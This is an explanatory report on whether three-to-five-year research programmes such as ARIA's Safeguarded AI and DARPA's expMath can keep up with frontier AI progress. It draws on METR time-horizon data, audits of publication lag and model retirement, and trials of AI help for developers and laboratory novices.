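# Whether multi-year research programmes can keep pace with frontier AI progress

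## What a multi-year research programme is and how fast frontier AI moves

A research programme is a set of funded projects with one stated goal, a budget, an end date and someone in charge of direction. Funders set up programmes when a problem needs several teams at once or more time than a single experiment takes. Plans of three to five years are common in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control) and related fields, but the AI systems that these programmes study or build on change within months. A team can therefore deliver what it promised on time and find that the work is no longer needed.

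### The life of a programme

Most programmes start from a thesis, a written argument that some goal is worthwhile and has recently become achievable. The programme director is responsible for the thesis, sets the programme's direction, and can propose to start, change or stop parts of the programme. DARPA, the research agency of the United States military, calls its programme directors "program managers". According to its *Program Managers*, they conceive the work, plan it and define its milestones.

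The funder then publishes a solicitation, which states what it will pay for and by when. In a typical one, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) sought one team for the machine-learning part of a £59 million programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI. ARIA offered £18 million and expected a proposal of 30 to 50 pages. Applicants had to name the research directions they would try, divide money, computing power and staff between four technical objectives, and choose metrics for each. Up to 40 of the pages were for organisational questions, such as the new body's legal form and its board's powers.

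To choose among the proposals, ARIA planned to screen them for compliance, send them to internal and external evaluators and interview a shortlist. The call opened on 25 June 2025, with proposals due on 1 October and a decision planned for 17 November. ARIA allowed up to four more weeks for due diligence and signature, and expected work to begin early in 2026.

A contract turns the proposal into obligations. It sets out deliverables, which are the results the team must hand over, and milestones, which are dated intermediate results the funder uses to judge progress. In ARIA's call, applicants drafted their own milestones, which they would settle with the programme team at the start of the project, and had to submit a short report on progress and costs every quarter. Milestones also tie teams together, because a late result from one team delays those that build on it. One ARIA group had until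 September 2026 to deliver the specification of a mathematical language, two others had about a year to turn it into working software, and the machine-learning team would then maintain the code.

Some dates are review points, when the funder can continue, change or stop part of the programme. ARIA had planned one for July 2026, when it would narrow the practical applications to between two and four. The programme is scheduled to run until the end of 2027, but ARIA moved away from the machine-learning part in late 2025. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the pace of frontier AI as the reason.

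Typical programme lengths fall in a fairly narrow range. DARPA said in 2016 that its programmes lasted three to five years on average, and that about 100 managers ran roughly 250 at a time. Managers typically serve less than five years, so a programme that starts late in a manager's term will probably outlast it. Focused research organisations (FROs), non-profit teams that exist for a limited term to build one scientific tool or dataset, can run longer. Convergent Research, which launches FROs, looked for projects that needed 10 to 30 staff, $20–50 million and three to seven years, according to *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025), which its founders co-wrote. ARIA's machine-learning team would have had only two years. University grants commonly last three to five years, though this varies considerably between funders and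 disciplines.

### How fast the frontier moves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. The best-known measure of how quickly these models improve comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate (50% unless stated otherwise), measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

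To find an AI agent's 50% time horizon, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its hundred-odd tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. The agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and the time horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

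*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Lee (2026), brings together METR figures on the length of tasks that AI models can manage. OpenAI's GPT-4 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2023. Its successor o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the starting date. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put it at about seven months over six years of models. Using a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) found 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 89-day figure is based on about two years of releases and predates a correction METR made to its measurements in March 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon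 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, which is close to the 131-day estimate and is probably the most sensible single number to use.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score per model. Epoch estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The technology site iXBT (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* that OpenAI, using its own version of the index, counts 16.4 points a year since August 2025, but acknowledges that its models score higher on that version than on the original. A point on this scale has no natural meaning. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam relays a rule of thumb that five points corresponded to one doubling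 of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 to 16 points a year, the time horizon would double about three times a year, or once every four months. This agrees with METR's estimate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the rule comes from METR's own sample of models.

METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the strongest models. To measure a model, METR needs tasks that the model solves and harder ones that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and its estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR released the enlarged suite with Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January 2026. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The enlarged suite was therefore able to measure the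 strongest models for a little over three months, about as long as ARIA gave its applicants to write a proposal.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a newer update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

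The rate of progress may also be rising. METR studied internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This may matter more to anyone who plans research than the estimate itself, because it shows that specialists who track AI progress professionally misjudged it over a single year.

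### What the doubling times imply over 36 months

Suppose a three-year programme starts when the strongest model has a horizon of 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power 36/*d* over the programme. The last column below assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Growth | 12 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.1 | about 35-fold | about 10 working weeks |
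| 131 days | 8.4 | about 330-fold | about 2 working years |
| 4 months | 9 | 512-fold | about 3 working years |
| 89 days | 12.3 | about 5,000-fold | about 30 working years |

These figures illustrate how compounding works, but they are a poor forecast. All four doubling times describe roughly the same history, yet the outcomes differ by a factor of more than 100 because any error in the growth rate compounds. The starting point is also uncertain by a factor of about 13, judging by the interval around Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody could measure the 30-year horizon in the bottom row. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so a 30-year horizon would require single, coherent pieces of work that take a skilled person a whole career, and nobody has timed humans attempting those. The trend could also speed up or slow down long before then.

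Even the slowest row is fast enough to disrupt a plan. A team that designs its project around models that can do a day's work would finish it when models can do a few months' work.

### Progress on real research tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Most research is messier. METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when people score the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

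Naam has tried to quantify the gap using data that Google and OpenAI released about their own use of AI. He estimates that agents can handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. (He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools.) Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the length of real tasks agents could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from METR's trend.

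OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's agents did on tasks half as long. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task that agents could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. They may not have been comparable, because iXBT also reports OpenAI's warning that staff could have delegated a different mix of work as the models improved. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

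Naam and OpenAI could both be right, because he looks at what agents do reliably, while OpenAI's percentages concern tasks that agents still fail more often than not. Agents may be finishing long tasks much more often than before without having become reliable on short ones.

METR ran a more open-ended test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model in the shortest possible time. It gave six models up to $10,000 each per run and started them from a highly optimised entry. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contributors spend roughly $2,500 of working time per 1% speedup, so $10,000 of human effort might have produced 4%. This is good evidence that agents were still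 weak at finding new ideas for a mature problem. It is not much evidence of how fast they are improving, since only the newer models achieved any speedup.

There is therefore strong evidence of a wide gap between how models perform on benchmarks and on real work. The evidence that their performance on real work is also improving more slowly is weaker, because it relies on one analyst's adjusted figures for a few months at one company. A prudent programme director would plan for the range of tasks models can sometimes do to change rapidly, and for the range they can do reliably to change more slowly and unevenly.

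### What it means to keep pace

A research programme keeps pace with frontier AI if its results are still wanted and still true when they arrive, even if it moves more slowly than the AI companies. Results are still wanted if somebody would choose them over what they could by then easily get elsewhere, and still true if they hold for current systems as well as the ones the team studied.

Work that fails on either count is overtaken. A study of how one model misleads its testers can remain correct about that model but be wrong about every model in use. A specialised tool can do everything its makers promised and still be redundant because any general-purpose model can do the same job by then. Neither failure has much to do with the team's speed, and a slow team may avoid both if its result does not depend on the current generation of models.

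ARIA required applicants to predict how their metrics would change over two years as a result of their own work, while also accounting for "generic AI capabilities improvements (assuming no slowdown)". A programme adds only the improvement beyond what general progress would have produced by the end date. If general progress alone would reach the target by then, the funding only achieves it sooner.

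## The delay from plan to award to published result

A three-year programme takes longer than three years because the funder needs months to get from first notice to signed contracts, and the team needs more time afterwards to publish.

DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics programme (expMath) is a useful case because most of its steps are on public record and AI has advanced very fast in its field. DARPA wants an AI collaborator that would speed up progress in pure mathematics by orders of magnitude. In its solicitation, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), the agency asked for systems that can break a theorem into lemmas, the smaller results that together prove it. They should also translate between ordinary mathematical writing and a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

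### Thirteen months before the research began

Intelligence Community News' *DARPA introduces expMath program* dates the first public notice of the programme to 7 February 2025. The best-documented award, to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), is worth up to $5.05 million and runs from 18 March 2026 to 18 March 2029, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* (2026), a commercial copy of the federal contract record.

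| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice to published solicitation | 7 February 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 12 weeks |
| Writing proposals | 30 April 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 11 weeks |
| Review, selection and contract | 15 July 2025 | 18 March 2026 | 35 weeks |
| Research | 18 March 2026 | 18 March 2029 | 156 weeks |

The first three stages took 404 days, or about 13 months. If the time horizon of frontier models doubles every four months, it grows about tenfold in that time. More than half of those 404 days passed after the deadline, when applicants had already committed to an approach in writing. DARPA had told them to budget for a start on 1 January 2026, but UCLA's contract began two and a half months later.

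Other teams announced their awards over the next two months. The University of Maryland announced its award on 23 March (Brachfeld, 2026, *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*). UCLA followed on 3 April, New York University (NYU) on 24 April (NYU VIDA Center, 2026, *VIDA Center's Claudio Silva & Chinmay Hegde to Participate in Federal Effort*), and a team from UC Irvine and the University of Southern California on 18 May. Universities often announce awards some weeks after signing, so these dates don't show exactly when each team started. DARPA selected 13 university-based teams on 21 March, according to *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (UCLA Samueli, 2026). That is three days after UCLA's contract began, so one of these dates is probably approximate.

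DARPA's solicitation is dated 3 March 2025, but the federal grants website lists DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* as posted on 30 April. DARPA's *Math + AI = Tomorrow's breakthroughs* (2025) also gives 30 April. On 23 April, DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) still referred applicants to the solicitation "on release". Applicants therefore probably had the full text for 11 weeks, rather than the 19 that the printed date implies.

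DARPA's programme page, *expMath*, dates the kickoff event to March 2025, before applicants could read the solicitation. The event much more likely took place in March 2026, when DARPA chose the teams. The listed speakers also included the chief executive of Axiom, a start-up that emerged from secrecy only in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025). DARPA had not corrected the page by June 2026, so the later date remains an inference.

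### What AI did in mathematics in the meantime

DARPA's solicitation described existing AI work as aimed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, rather than at professional mathematics. That was a fair description in early 2025. In July 2025, the month proposals were due, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores at the Olympiad. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist who later joined UCLA's expMath team, says in IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason* that this came earlier than expected. He also thought the comparison with human contestants was unfair, because an AI system can simulate several solvers working together.

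A result in February 2026 was much closer to what DARPA was about to fund. Mathematicians working with Gauss, a model from the company Math Inc., completed a machine-checked version of the proofs that had won Maryna Viazovska the Fields Medal, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). Two months later, NYU announced that its expMath team would automate the translation of mathematical papers into Lean. Experts need between a day and several weeks to translate one page by hand, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*.

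Gauss did not make NYU's project redundant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told the Stanford symposium that existing libraries of formal mathematics have large gaps, and he worries that AI will formalise definitions incorrectly. But a team that wrote its proposal in July 2025 had to guess what would already exist when it started work. Chinmay Hegde, who co-leads the NYU project, said at the announcement that AI capable of research-level mathematics would have seemed like science fiction 18 months earlier.

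Many leading mathematicians were still sceptical at the start of 2026. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, said in The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. By June, Mint's *AI models could offer mathematicians a common language* was reporting that models had solved long-standing open questions in the previous few months.

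The largest claims date from the end of the year. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a Dutch draft of 27 November, lists several famous problems as resolved with substantial help from AI, including two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. In early December the news aggregator behind AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* carried reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with the company's model Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not decided who would receive the prize if the claim holds.

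The Gauss result is the most reliable of these claims, because a computer has checked the proof line by line. The Olympiad scores come from company announcements. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann claims are best treated as unverified for now, since their sources are a discussion draft and a news aggregator. A proof in Lean removes most of the doubt about individual steps, but people still have to check that the formal statement and definitions mean what mathematicians intended. Lean co-founder Leo de Moura made this point at the Stanford symposium.

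If the claims hold up, AI has helped settle two of the three best-known problems that DARPA named in the solicitation, less than nine months into three-year contracts. The third is whether P equals NP, the central open question in computational complexity. DARPA used the three problems to mark out the fields in which it would test the new systems, and never asked its teams to solve them. Still, the programme page describes a "wide gap" between the best AI and research in pure mathematics, and that gap was much narrower by the end of 2026, even without the unverified claims.

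### Targets from 2025, tests until 2029

DARPA's targets require the systems to correctly predict and prove lemmas in 90% of evaluation problems and to reach solutions 100 times faster than a graduate student working by hand.

DARPA left the exact design of the tests to separate evaluation teams but suggested a method. Evaluators remove one or more lemmas from a paper or textbook. The system must then propose each missing lemma or an equivalent, formalise it, prove it and state the proof in natural language. Evaluations take place every six months, and the teams being tested hand over their software about a month before each one. In its answers to applicants, DARPA said that the evaluations would focus on fully automated systems, that human participants would take part only to check the speed claim, and that it had no plan to drop weaker teams partway through.

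DARPA appears to have kept its original targets. The federal listing shows two amendments, from 13 May and 10 June 2025, but the only change noted in the amended text is one extra week for proposals. Neither the listing nor the programme page showed new targets as of June 2026. DARPA may have agreed different milestones in individual contracts, which are not public.

Neither target takes general-purpose AI into account. A graduate student will be about as fast in 2029 as in 2025, so a team could meet both targets, 90% and a hundredfold speedup, and still have built something worse than a model anyone can rent. ARIA's call avoided this problem by requiring applicants to allow for general AI progress.

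DARPA could fix most of this without changing the targets. Every six months, the evaluators could give the same missing lemmas to the best general models available and publish the scores side by side. The solicitation did not require this, but the programme probably has people who could do it. FirstIgnite's *UC Irvine & USC Secure $2.6M DARPA Grant for AI in Math* (2026) describes a three-year project to measure how well AI tools help mathematicians with unsolved problems.

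### From experiment to publication

Publishing adds delay after the research. If an expMath team gets a result six months into its contract and a journal publishes it six months later, the result appears about 25 months after DARPA first announced the programme. The team will have spent only six of those months on the research.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far published AI evaluations lag behind the frontier. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task. The largest identified group came from medicine, and others came from law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. For each paper, they compared the ECI score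 of the strongest model tested with that of the strongest model publicly available on the test date.

Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers they could score. At the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year, that is about nine months of progress. But most papers don't give a test date, and for those Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 scored papers that did give one, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months of progress.

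Researchers who report their test dates may be more careful and use newer models. The 180-day assumption could also explain much of the difference. Gringras and Salahshoor chose it to match the typical time between submission and publication, which leaves out the time a team spends writing up its results before submitting them. The overall median fell to 3.83, close to the figure for the dated papers, when they assumed a full year, and rose to 14.84 when they assumed no delay.

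The 14.84 figure may be the most useful of these for planning research, because it measures roughly how far behind the frontier the tested models were at publication and barely depends on guessing when the tests took place. By that measure, the typical paper was about a year out of date when it appeared. The audit cannot show how much of that year came from testing old models and how much from publishing slowly.

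Some of the gap has causes other than delay. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was already available, most often GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4. Many papers also give the model's name only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5. Interpreting that name according to the paper's date lowers the median gap to 9.01 points. But the gap seems to be widening by about four points a year. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most commonly tested model in early 2026.

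Gringras and Salahshoor caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not repeat any of the evaluations, so they don't know which findings would change with a newer model. A stronger model would probably pass any test that an older one passed, but where the older model failed, only a new test can show whether the stronger one would fail for the same reason or succeed easily. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference. That is some evidence against the idea that old models account for most of the pessimistic findings, though it doesn't show that any particular paper's conclusion still holds.

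The bigger risk is that readers will plan around limitations that AI no longer has. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of these papers' abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general when the researchers tested particular models. A programme director who relies on such an abstract may therefore misjudge what AI cannot yet do.

Old results can also become impossible to check. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, studied what happens when companies withdraw models that researchers used. They took about 61,000 abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and had a language model extract the names of the AI models used. They looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common ones. This gave 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers.

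In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it. In 2.9%, the model had already been retired when the paper came out. Where a retirement date was known, the mean time from publication to retirement was 546 days. The true share at risk may be higher, since some popular models such as GPT-4o had no announced date and companies can change a model without changing its name. However, Wolfrath and colleagues read only abstracts, and human reviewers checked just 50 of the extractions.

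Multi-year programmes are more exposed to model retirement than single papers. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the papers that cite it appeared after its retirement. Its 16 months of availability would cover less than half of an expMath contract. A team that measures its starting point on a commercial model in the first year may be unable to repeat the measurement in the third.

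### Faster awards

DARPA can plan to move faster than it did with expMath. In April 2026 another of its offices published *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)*, a call for research on how AI agents exchange information. Proposals were due ten weeks later, and DARPA planned to start the work 13 weeks after that. According to Granted's *DARPA & Defense*, a blog on grant applications, the same office takes proposals at any time until August 2027 and has a 30-day award process for requests of up to $2 million.

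| Route | Time to write a proposal | Deadline to start | Size of award |
|---|---|---|---|
| expMath, as planned | 11 weeks | 24 weeks | not set in advance |
| expMath, actual (UCLA) | 11 weeks | 35 weeks | $5 million over 36 months |
| MATHBAC, as planned | 10 weeks | 13 weeks | up to $2 million for the first 16 months |
| ARIA's machine-learning call, as planned | 14 weeks | about 11 weeks to signature | £18 million |
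| DARPA's accelerated path, as advertised | no deadline | 30 days to award | up to $2 million |

Only the UCLA row gives an actual wait, which was nearly 50% longer than planned. The other plans could slip by a similar amount. ARIA changed course before its schedule was fully tested. Even so, it planned to award much more money than DARPA gave UCLA, and to do so in less than a third of the time, so large awards don't have to be slow.

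DARPA's quick routes make small awards and leave more decisions for later. A MATHBAC team is funded for 16 months and needs a further decision before it can start the second phase, so it may find it hard to promise a new researcher a three-year job. Officials who judge proposals as they arrive also cannot compare all the candidates for one goal. DARPA received 43 bids for expMath, and a month is not long to find the best 13. Still, for a project that depends on what models can do this year, a small award in one month is probably worth more than a large one in eight months.

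### Faster results

Evaluations can move faster as well. In December 2025 a group of mathematicians met in Berkeley to collect ten research problems they had solved but not yet published. They released the problems on 5 February 2026 and planned to release the solutions eight days later, as Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) reported. The project, First Proof, went from choosing problems to testing AI systems in about two months. It was meant to measure much the same thing as DARPA's evaluation teams, and it finished its first round before the expMath contracts began.

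First Proof gave up precision. A system that solves nine problems out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 60% and 98%. Such a result can show whether AI can do research mathematics at all, but not whether a system has met DARPA's 90% target. Evaluators would need hundreds of problems to determine that, and those take time to assemble.

Researchers can avoid most of the wait for a journal by posting a preprint online, but readers then get results that no independent reviewer has checked. Gringras and Salahshoor's search for papers ended on 1 April 2026, and they posted a first version of their audit on 5 May. With the 180-day delay they assume for other papers, it would have come out in November. Posting early doesn't shorten the months a team spends on testing and writing, or make up for a poor choice of model at the outset.

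The most direct remedy is to keep the test and rerun it whenever an important model comes out. A research group can then publish a series of dated scores instead of a single verdict on "AI". Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for access to the models and make grants conditional on reporting exactly which model the team tested, when and with what settings. This would cost little compared with the research itself.

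To rerun a test, evaluators have to keep its questions secret, since a model may have seen published ones in training, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the test. They also need access to the old model if they change the test and want to compare scores. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend models with openly available weights for work that others must be able to repeat, because researchers can store a copy. A team that tests only open models can repeat its work for years, but it may have to start some way behind the frontier.

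## Which research outputs are overtaken and which last

A year's delay ruins some research results and barely affects others, depending on what the project produces and what changes around it before it finishes.

### Five ways progress overtakes research

General models may acquire the ability that a project was trying to build. Teams usually build a specialised system because general models do the job badly, but AI companies keep improving those models, which is why ARIA moved away from the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) gives an example of how fast general models can improve. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and that GPT-5, released 15 months later, solved 74.9%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used different tools and prompts for the two models,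 but a team that had spent those 15 months raising GPT-4o's score to 60% would still have finished well behind a model that anyone could pay to use.

Other projects study AI systems, which companies replace before the results appear. Fast publication only partly solves this. Iacono describes a paper published three days after acceptance, when the newest model in it was already about 287 days old.

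A test can also become too easy to measure the strongest models, as METR's enlarged task suite did. Once every strong model scores close to the maximum, researchers can no longer use the test to tell them apart. According to a post by wunan on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic reported that one of its models had nearly reached the limit of all the company's tests of AI research ability. A team that had promised yearly scores on such a test could still deliver them on time, but nobody would learn much from them.

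Some projects depend on an assumption about policy or threats that proves false. A government may drop the rule that a project was meant to help enforce, or attackers may need different help from what the planners expected. Before the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) expected beginners to struggle with cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in the laboratory) because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the beginners who had only the internet managed it. A biosecurity programme that assumed cell culture would stop novices would have been mistaken.

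Finally, users may stop needing a tool because they change how they work, even if no model does the tool's job better. A program that helps people search technical documentation is useful mainly to people who write code themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial from early 2025 in which programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI. By spring 2026, half of the 349 technical workers in a survey by METR (2026) regularly used Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits code on its own. A better search program would not have led programmers to go back to spending much more of their time writing code and looking things up themselves.

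### Programmers with and without AI

Becker and colleagues at METR tested whether AI makes experienced programmers faster at their normal work. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

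Becker and colleagues then compared completion times, adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

The team looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could offer little help, and they expected too much of it. The projects were also large and complex, averaging over a million lines of code, and the AI tools lacked much of the unwritten knowledge about them. The tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions.

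Better models could plausibly fix the problems with reliability and complexity, so the result was likely to become outdated quickly. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that future models might speed up developers in exactly the same setting. One participant argued in a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that citing the result three months after the post would be a mistake.

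METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, a month after publishing the first. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and covered more than 800 tasks.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
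| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither group's result shows on its own that AI helped. METR still thinks AI probably made developers faster, and by more than it measured, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI might help most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

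The trial also reached the limit of what it could measure, though for an unusual reason. It needed people to work without AI, and fewer and fewer were willing to. Their reluctance is only weak evidence that AI was helping them, since developers in the first trial also thought AI made them faster and were wrong. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst tried to estimate how much the missing people and tasks matter. METR's data give an overall speedup of about 6%. The analyst got about 20% by choosing values that favour high speedups, and warned that this was not a best guess. The true effect in late 2025 therefore remains quite uncertain, but "AI slows experienced developers down" was no longer a safe claim by February 2026, seven months after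 it was published.

METR is changing the design. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. This last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be worse at detecting small effects. METR also plans to rely more on surveys and on records of how people use AI. Each change makes it harder to compare new results with the 2025 figure. A programme that had promised three annual rounds of the same trial would have had to either keep a design that had become unreliable or change it and lose comparability between rounds.

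The other main finding of the 2025 trial, that developers misjudged how much AI helped them, has held up better. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR warned that such answers may be too high and cited the 2025 trial as a reason. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about that trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in the value of their work. It could see public results from only two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

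Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to the survey, which weakens its results. METR knew of only one study, its own from 2025, that measured both people's beliefs and their performance on the same tasks. People may still overestimate how much AI helps them, but nobody can say by how much with current tools.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues studied whether AI helps beginners learn laboratory skills that someone could misuse. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks from 26 June 2025 on five tasks that together model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not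 know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

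The main result makes a very large benefit from AI unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible, so the result is not proof that AI did not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026. GPT-5 was available for only the last two weeks of the trial. By the month of publication, the time horizon of frontier models had quadrupled since GPT-5. This suggests that readers in February were learning about models well behind the current ones, though it doesn't measure how much better AI had become at helping beginners in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models, and that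 novices will probably get better at using AI.

Some of their findings will probably date faster than others. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a newer model might not make. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. A model that writes better instructions would not necessarily change that, but one that produces good demonstrations might.

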